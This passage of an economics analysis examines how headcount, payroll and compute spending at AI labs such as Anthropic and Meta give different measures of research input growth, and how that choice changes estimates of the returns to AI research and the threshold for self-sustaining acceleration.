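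If such a patent brought a firm an extra $10 million a year, staff would receive about $3 million of it, a 20% raise at a firm with a $15 million payroll. The research that led to the patent was over before the raise began, so anyone using payroll growth to measure research effort would place that effort in the wrong year and mistake the patent office's decision for a change in research labor.

Kline and co-authors interpret the larger gains of longer-serving employees as a sign that they are costly to replace. Meta instead spent enormous sums on newcomers and, if Bosworth was right, changed little for most existing staff, so profit sharing doesn't explain its spending well. Profit sharing may explain more at a company like Anthropic, where longer-serving employees hold shares that have multiplied in value. If profits and outside offers both affect pay, an analyst can't correct for bargaining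 by removing the effect of just one. The starting pay of a few AI researchers was the least stable price in the field in 2025, so starting pay would be a poor choice for a stable price of labor, even though the study's finding on new recruits might suggest using it.

### Equal pay by policy

Some employers try to keep bargaining out of pay. Anthropic states in its registration statement that "each co-founder is paid equal compensation", Gerut reports. The filing lists pay for only two of the seven co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, but the other five hold matching awards. Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant, told Gerut that equal pay among founders is unusual and that their pay usually becomes more closely tied to their positions over time.

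Because the founders are paid equally, their pay does not reflect differences in what they contribute to research. Anthropic's pay levels have the same effect for ordinary staff. The seven founders include a chief executive, a chief science officer and a chief compute officer, and some of their work has little to do with improving algorithms. Bidding can cause the opposite error, in which two researchers of similar ability earn very different amounts because only one attracted a rival's attention.

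A policy of equal pay may nevertheless help an analyst measure growth, because a rival's decision to approach some employees and not others doesn't affect payroll. But equal pay can still change over time. The Amodeis each received a salary of $654,167 in 2025, and in July 2026 both salaries rose to $1.4 million, a factor of 2.14. An analyst would still have to decide whether that was a change in the price of labor, and the fact that the raises were equal suggests that neither was a judgment about individual research.

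The policy also lasts only as long as employees accept it. Anthropic's founders each own about 1.4 to 1.5% of the company, so a few million dollars more in salary would matter little to them. A researcher with no such stake could leave for a lab that bases pay on outside offers. If the company then raised pay for everyone at her level to keep the rest, one rival's bid would increase labor input, as measured by pay, even for people the rival had never tried to hire.

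### The 2025 hires by late 2026

Tulloch announced his departure from Meta in September 2026, about 11 months after he joined. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, a new family of AI models with an assistant, and that his reasons were unclear. If Meta had hired him on the terms he refused, and the $1.5 billion had been spread evenly over six years, he would have earned about $230 million in 11 months. Pang had already gone to OpenAI, and Wang was still leading the laboratory where Tulloch worked.

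Some of Tulloch's former colleagues moved even more often. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that a group of Thinking Machines employees returned to OpenAI in January 2026. They included the co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who both left OpenAI again in August, Zoph for Google and Metz for Meta. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) describes Metz as the latest leading researcher to jump between several rival labs. Nobody has reported Metz's pay, but three moves with a 50% raise each time would multiply anyone's pay by about 3.4. Those moves would add no researchers to the field, and some working time would be lost to settling in.

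Team arrangements have also ended quickly. A Meta spokesperson said the company's arrangement with the startup Virtue AI "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). Short stays make multi-year packages a poor guide to yearly cost, because the company may pay a large bonus at the start and then keep the shares that a departing recruit hasn't earned.

In July 2025, Meta (2025) told investors that it was building an "elite, talent-dense team" and working on models that would push the frontier in the next year or so. By September 2026 it had released competitive models, a very cheap coding agent and, the day before Tulloch announced his departure, an agent that could send emails and shop online for its users, according to 凤凰网. The new recruits probably helped, but Meta was also spending heavily on data centers and had thousands of other engineers. The releases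 therefore don't show how much any recruit added, let alone whether someone with a $200 million package contributed a hundred times as much as someone with a $2 million one.

To measure how these researchers' pay relates to their contribution, Meta would need to compare similar projects with and without one of them, holding compute and the rest of the team constant. It would also need to publish what each person had been paid at their previous employer. Outsiders have only a handful of cases, which journalists noticed because the sums were extraordinary. These cases show that offers to a researcher can double within weeks and that some researchers turn down enormous sums, but they don't establish how pay relates to contribution for the thousands of researchers who received no such offer.

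A few exceptional packages could still make up most of a payroll. Lutz puts the median pay of a research scientist at Meta at around $400,000. A laboratory with 1,000 such scientists would spend $400 million a year on them. Ten recruits at $75 million each would add $750 million, nearly tripling the payroll while increasing the number of researchers by 1%. An analyst who couldn't verify those ten packages would be unsure of most of the laboratory's research labor as measured by pay.

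## How the choice of measure changes measured input growth

Anthropic's accounts allow several measures of labor to be compared for one company. The figures cover all its staff, including salespeople and lawyers, so they can show how far the measures differ but not how fast Anthropic's research labor grew. A true wage-weighted index would need the number of people in each grade, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

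### Headcount since 2023

Pasricha gives 85 employees at the start of what appears to be 2023 and 300 near its end. EconoTimes takes the later counts from the filing. To compare periods of different length, each growth factor has to be converted to a yearly rate:

yearly growth = (end / start)^(1 / years)

| Period | Start | End | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 85 | 300 | 3.5 times |
| 2024 | 300 | 940 | 3.1 times |
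| January 2025 to September 2026 | 940 | 5,300 | 2.7 times |
| Whole period | 85 | 5,300 | 3.0 times |

The early counts are uncertain. Fortune puts the staff at fewer than 200 in late 2023, in which case the workforce would have grown less than 2.4-fold in 2023 and more than 4.7-fold in 2024. Using this count shifts growth between the two years but doesn't change the two-year total. An error in the starting count matters more because it does change the total. Contrary Research reports 1,097 employees in 2025, an increase of 471% since 2022, which implies about 190 people in 2022 instead of 85. Starting from 190, the workforce would have grown 2.4-fold a year over the whole period.

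Fortune also gives a count of about 2,300, apparently for late 2025. A count growing steadily from 940 to 5,300 would have passed 2,300 in late November 2025, so assuming steady growth since the end of 2024 looks reasonable.

### One year of payroll

Payroll is harder to trace back to 2023. The clearest comparison is between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Personnel cost in the second period was 5.86 times that in the first, a rise of 486%. If hiring was steady, average headcount was 2.69 times as high, so the average employee cost about 2.2 times as much as a year before (5.86 / 2.69).

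Cash pay grew much more slowly, but its exact growth is uncertain because EconoTimes gives the increase, $510 million, without the starting level. If c is cash pay in the first half of 2025, in millions of dollars, it grew by a factor of:

1 + 510 / c

Total personnel cost in that half-year was about $538 million, so cash pay at least roughly doubled. If cash was half of the total, it grew 2.9 times, and cash pay per employee would have been about $440,000 a year in early 2025 and $480,000 in early 2026. This fits the third quarter of 2026, when personnel costs other than shares, including benefits and payroll taxes, were about $540,000 per employee at a yearly rate. If cash had been three-quarters of the total, cash pay per employee in early 2026 would have been about $560,000, more than the $540,000 that included benefits and payroll taxes.

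An analyst needs a deflator to remove price changes from total compensation. Two possible deflators are the pay of graduates in general, assumed here to rise 4% a year, and the pay of AI specialists at a fixed grade, assumed to rise 50% a year. The second rate is little more than a guess, since no public index tracks the pay of AI specialists at a fixed grade.

| Measure | Calculation | Growth in a year |
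|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Steady growth from 940 to 5,300 | 2.7 times |
| Cash pay | Half of personnel cost in early 2025 | 2.9 times |
| Total compensation, divided by AI specialists' pay | 5.86 / 1.50 | 3.9 times |
| Total compensation, divided by graduates' pay | 5.86 / 1.04 | 5.6 times |
| Total compensation | As reported | 5.9 times |

The highest figure is more than twice the lowest after one year. If both rates continued for three years, headcount would grow about 19-fold and payroll about 200-fold.

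Most of the difference comes from shares, whose cost rose by nearly four times as many dollars as cash pay. Anthropic attributed the increase to hiring, but hiring alone can't explain why the average employee cost more than twice as much. Higher share values, larger awards and the early 2026 share sale could all have contributed, but the totals don't show how much each one added.

A wage-weighted index would probably fall near the bottom of this range unless Anthropic's mix of staff changed a lot. In the hypothetical company used earlier to compare the formulas, a shift toward senior researchers added about 15% to labor per head. The same shift at Anthropic would raise the figure from 2.7 to about 3.1.

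### A year earlier and a quarter later

A rough check is possible for 2025. Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, relays Reuters' figures from a draft of the filing. Anthropic's operating expenses that year were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. The remaining $5.32 billion is an upper limit on personnel cost.

The same figures give a limit for 2024. Revenue grew 12-fold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, so it was about $0.38 billion in 2024. Adding the 2024 operating loss of $2.98 billion gives expenses of $3.36 billion. Compute cost $2.44 billion, a third of its 2025 level, which leaves about $0.92 billion for everything else. Spending on everything except compute therefore rose about 5.8-fold from 2024 to 2025.

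Some of that increase was unrelated to staff. Fortune notes that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors. If the company recorded the settlement that year, its remaining costs grew about 4.2 times, while average headcount grew about 2.9 times. Pay per employee may therefore have been rising already, but those costs also include marketing, offices and other legal bills.

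The most recent data show the opposite pattern, with payroll growing more slowly than headcount. Personnel cost averaged $1.58 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026, and Kabir reports $1.7 billion for the third quarter, an increase of 8%. Average headcount rose by about 44% between the same two periods. Because their midpoints are four and a half months apart, these increases imply that payroll was growing by a factor of about 1.2 a year and headcount by a factor of 2.7. An analyst who used payroll would conclude that growth in labor had slowed sharply, even though hiring was still rapid.

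The slowdown may be an accounting effect, because the share sale and front-loaded awards could have inflated first-half costs. Such effects average out only over several years of payroll data, and Anthropic grew so much in those years that it was a very different company by the end.

Total spending would be a worse measure of research input than payroll. According to Nolan, operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, which is 7.4-fold growth at a yearly rate. Without the $2 billion of donation-matching charges in the third quarter, the rate would be about 4.6-fold. Most of the rest was compute.

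### From payroll to the returns to research

In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experimental compute all triple each year, so r is 1. Suppose that payroll grows eightfold because pay per person also rises by a factor of 2.67, and that labor is a third of research spending. The growth of research input in log terms is then:

with headcount: ⅓ × ln 3 + ⅔ × ln 3 = 1.10

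with payroll: ⅓ × ln 8 + ⅔ × ln 3 = 1.43

Efficiency still grows by ln 3, or 1.10, so r falls from 1 to 1.10 / 1.43, or 0.77.

The change also raises the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without more staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying training compute by 2.72 (one unit of natural logarithm) adds 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. They assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency adds as much. For each extra point, research effort then has to rise by at least:

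1 / (6.5 × r)

At r = 1 this is about 15%, and at r = 0.77 it is about 20%. Anthropic's own growth figures, with the same one-third share and compute still tripling, give less extreme results:

| Measure of labor | Growth in research input (log) | r | Required gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1.06 | 1.03 | 14.9% |
| Cash pay | 1.09 | 1.01 | 15.2% |
| Total compensation, divided by AI specialists' pay | 1.19 | 0.93 | 16.6% |
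| Total compensation, divided by graduates' pay | 1.31 | 0.84 | 18.3% |
| Total compensation | 1.32 | 0.83 | 18.5% |

Labor growth differs by a factor of more than two between the first row and the last, but r differs by only about a fifth because labor has a third of the weight. Even so, r is above 1 with headcount or cash pay and below 1 with any version of total compensation. The slow payroll growth of summer 2026 would give an r of 1.37 and a threshold of about 11%. Measured by payroll, the same company in the same year can appear well below or well above the point at which returns are high enough for acceleration after full automation.

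A difference of a few percentage points in the threshold becomes large when it accumulates over several models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. To meet the condition throughout, research productivity would have had to rise roughly 12-fold between the two models at about 15% per point, or 24-fold at 20% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which is less than either threshold requires, and Cunningham and colleagues consider even that very likely an overestimate.

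But comparing the fourfold gain with the 20% threshold mixes two units. The engineers estimated how much more work they got done, while the 20% comes from a calculation that counts raises as extra work. If the raises only changed the price of labor, the correct threshold is still 15%, and using 20% makes acceleration look further away than it is.

The choice between headcount and payroll is also less important if software is improving much faster than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for all software improvements together. Some of these cover only the first stage of training, so they don't all measure the same thing. With staff and compute tripling as before, the results are:

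| Yearly growth in efficiency | r with headcount | r with eightfold payroll |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 1.62 |

The choice of measure determines whether r is above or below 1 only if efficiency grows by a factor of between 3 and about 4.2 a year. Several estimates are in or near that range, but if efficiency grows tenfold a year, even the crudest payroll figure gives an r well above 1.

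Estimates of headcount growth at leading AI companies range from a doubling to a tripling, and Cunningham and colleagues chose a tripling. If headcount doubled, r would be 1.14 rather than 1.

### Labor's share of research spending

Cunningham and colleagues cite *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a June 2024 Epoch AI study by Ben Cottier and colleagues, for the estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. The estimate is now more than two years old. It also covers the cost of particular models, not a company's yearly research budget, which also pays for work that never leads to a released model.

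Anthropic's accounts suggest that labor's share may be lower today. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $3.15 billion on staff and $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, so staff made up 26% of the total. In the third quarter, when compute spending was nearly $10 billion, staff made up about 15%. The staff figures include salespeople, and the compute figures include chips that serve customers. Excluding the salespeople would lower labor's share and excluding those chips would raise it, so labor's share of research spending could be higher or lower than these percentages.

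The next table varies the share while staff, compute and efficiency all triple. Headcount would give r = 1 in every row.

| Labor's share | r if payroll grows 5.9-fold | r if payroll grows eightfold | Required gain per ECI point, eightfold payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 17% |
| 26% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 19% |
| 33% | 0.83 | 0.77 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 22% |

When labor's share is 15%, even multiplying payroll by eight lowers r by only 0.12. As companies spend more of their research budgets on compute, errors in pay matter less and errors in the price of compute matter more.

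The measure of pay also affects labor's share of combined spending. Leaving out stock compensation lowers the share for Anthropic's staff in the first half of 2026 from 26% to at most 12%. An analyst who measures labor growth by headcount still needs total compensation to weight that growth, because the weight depends on what a researcher costs the company compared with chips.

The price of compute can change r as much as the treatment of pay can. Dina reports that Anthropic's compute spending tripled in 2025. If the price of compute fell by 30% that year, the quantity rose 4.3-fold. With staff tripling and a one-third share for labor, r would be 0.82, about the same as in the calculation with Anthropic's raw payroll. But the average price may have risen instead. According to the filing Nolan quotes, compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under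 multi-year deals. If a shift to short-term compute raised the average price by 20%, tripled spending would buy only 2.5 times as much, and r would be 1.12. Even with wages handled correctly, an analyst who doesn't know how the price of compute changed may not be able to tell whether r is above or below 1.

### When headcount misses better staff

So far the examples have treated raises mainly as changes in price. If staff are really getting better, headcount is the measure that goes wrong. Suppose that the number of researchers triples and that the average researcher also contributes 50% more than a year before. Research labor then grows 4.5 times:

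⅓ × ln 4.5 + ⅔ × ln 3 = 1.23

The correct r is 1.10 / 1.23, or 0.89. An analyst who uses headcount would report 1.00 and set the threshold for acceleration at 15% per ECI point when it should be 17%. If the average researcher contributed 2.67 times as much as before, the eightfold rise in payroll would measure input growth exactly, and r would be 0.77.

Anthropic has tried to hire better people. Contrary Research quotes Dario Amodei as saying in 2024 that "talent density beats talent mass" and that the company had focused on senior recruits from top companies and on theoretical physicists who learn fast. A chief executive has good reason to describe his recruits this way, and the statement includes no rate of improvement. Payroll is an accurate measure for the year to early 2026 only if the average employee became 2.2 times as productive over that year. New recruits made up most of the staff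 by the end of the year, so a large change in quality is possible, but more than doubling it while hiring thousands of people would be remarkable.

Headcount can also overstate the growth of research labor, when other staff grow faster than researchers. Fortune describes Anthropic in late 2025 as hiring "an army of salespeople", along with customer support engineers and marketing staff. Suppose that researchers fell from 60% of the staff at the start of 2023 to 30% in September 2026. If total headcount grew 3.0 times a year, the number of researchers would have grown 2.5 times a year. If the average researcher also became about 20% more productive each year, the two errors would cancel, and growth in total headcount would happen to match growth in research labor.

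To separate these effects, an analyst would need staff numbers by grade and evidence on whether people in a given grade do better work than their predecessors. That evidence is becoming harder to collect because researchers now do much of their work with AI, so a gain in a person's output may come from the tools.

### AI labor outside the payroll

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. This use does not appear in payroll, but over 250 working days it comes to $600,000 a year, about two-fifths of what an average Anthropic employee cost in the third quarter. The real cost to OpenAI is probably below list price. Total use could still be well above the median times the number of researchers if a few people run very large teams of agents.

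The growth of AI labor matters more for r than its present size. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must therefore have started at 1% or less. They left AI labor out of their calibration because nobody outside the companies knows its share of research spending, and because their figure for efficiency growth comes from a study published in 2024, before coding agents were common.

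Even a small share can matter at that speed. Suppose that AI labor grows 100-fold in six months and rises from 0.05% to 5% of research spending, an average of about 2.5%. Staff and experimental compute continue to grow at a rate that triples them each year, so they grow by 0.55 in log terms over the six months:

0.025 × ln 100 + 0.975 × 0.55 = 0.65

Research input grows at a rate of 1.30 per year instead of 1.10, and r is 0.84 if efficiency is still tripling. But the agents may be making efficiency grow faster. Growth would then no longer be steady, and the ratio of the two growth rates would no longer be a reliable estimate of r.

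Chan and colleagues report that AI systems did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Researchers' pay can rise even as human work becomes a smaller part of research input, because the tasks that remain for people become more valuable.

Suppose that a research project used to take ten days of a researcher's time and now takes four, because agents write the code and run the tests. The example leaves out compute for experiments and values AI use at OpenAI's $2,400 a day:

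| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-days per project | 10 | 4 |
| Pay per researcher-day | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| AI use per researcher-day | None | $2,400 |
| Cost of a project | $40,000 | $33,600 |
| Human share of the cost | 100% | 71% |

Each researcher can now finish 2.5 times as many projects, so rival companies will offer researchers more, and in this example pay rises by half. The number of staff stays the same, so research input is unchanged if measured by headcount and 1.5 times as large if measured by payroll, while the amount of research is 2.5 times as large. Payroll understates the growth here because it leaves out the agents, whereas in the earlier examples it overstated growth because it rose with raises that didn't reflect more work.

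Total spending gives the right answer if the analyst includes AI use and deflates correctly. For every project the staff used to complete, spending rises from $40,000 to 2.5 × $33,600, or $84,000, which is a factor of 2.1. The cost of a project has fallen by 16%, so the deflated increase is 2.1 / 0.84, or a factor of 2.5. In practice, it is hard to find research projects similar enough to compare their cost across years.

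The rise in pay may not last. Once agents can also do the remaining four days of work to the same standard, a company has no reason to pay a researcher more than the agents would cost. Payroll could then shrink while research input grows faster than before.

### What the capital share would add

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track the capital share of their research spending, the part that goes to capital such as compute instead of to people. They consider this relatively straightforward for companies to do. For governments, they suggest confidential reporting, with results perhaps published only as industry totals.

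Labor's weight is what remains after the capital share, so a current capital share would allow the one-third estimate of labor's weight from 2024 to be updated. If the capital share were 85%, the error from using an eightfold payroll would shrink to 0.12, as in the table of shares above. A yearly series would also show whether companies were moving money from people to machines.

However, the capital share alone can mislead analysts about automation. Suppose a company spends $100 million on researchers and $200 million on compute, a capital share of 67%. If bidding by rivals doubles its researchers' pay, the share falls to 50%, even though the company uses AI as much as before. In the research project example, the raise also hides part of the shift to AI. At the old pay of $4,000 a day, the human share of the cost would have fallen to 63% instead of 71%. An analyst would therefore also need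 headcount to tell a change in pay from a change in the number of people. The proposal includes headcount as a separate metric, along with how companies distribute their compute and how researchers spend their time.

Measuring input growth requires data on how compute is distributed, because chips that run experiments and chips that run AI researchers both count as capital. A company that doubles its experiments and a company that replaces half its engineers with agents could report the same capital share. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues ask for spending to be broken down into people, compute for experiments and compute for AI labor, which would distinguish the two cases.

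That three-way division could also help estimate how close a company is to self-sustaining acceleration. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the response of research effort to a one-point gain in ECI is γ × S_K, where S_K is AI labor's share of research spending and γ measures the value of that gain in terms of extra copies of the same model. Older estimates imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3, so a one-point gain is worth roughly as much as running 15 to 30% more copies.

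If γ is 0.3, its upper value, AI labor would have to reach about 51% of research spending to meet the 15% threshold. Measuring labor by the eightfold payroll would raise the threshold to 20% and the required share to about 67%. If γ is 0.15, its lower value, even a 100% share would meet neither threshold. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the figures for γ are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks and models.
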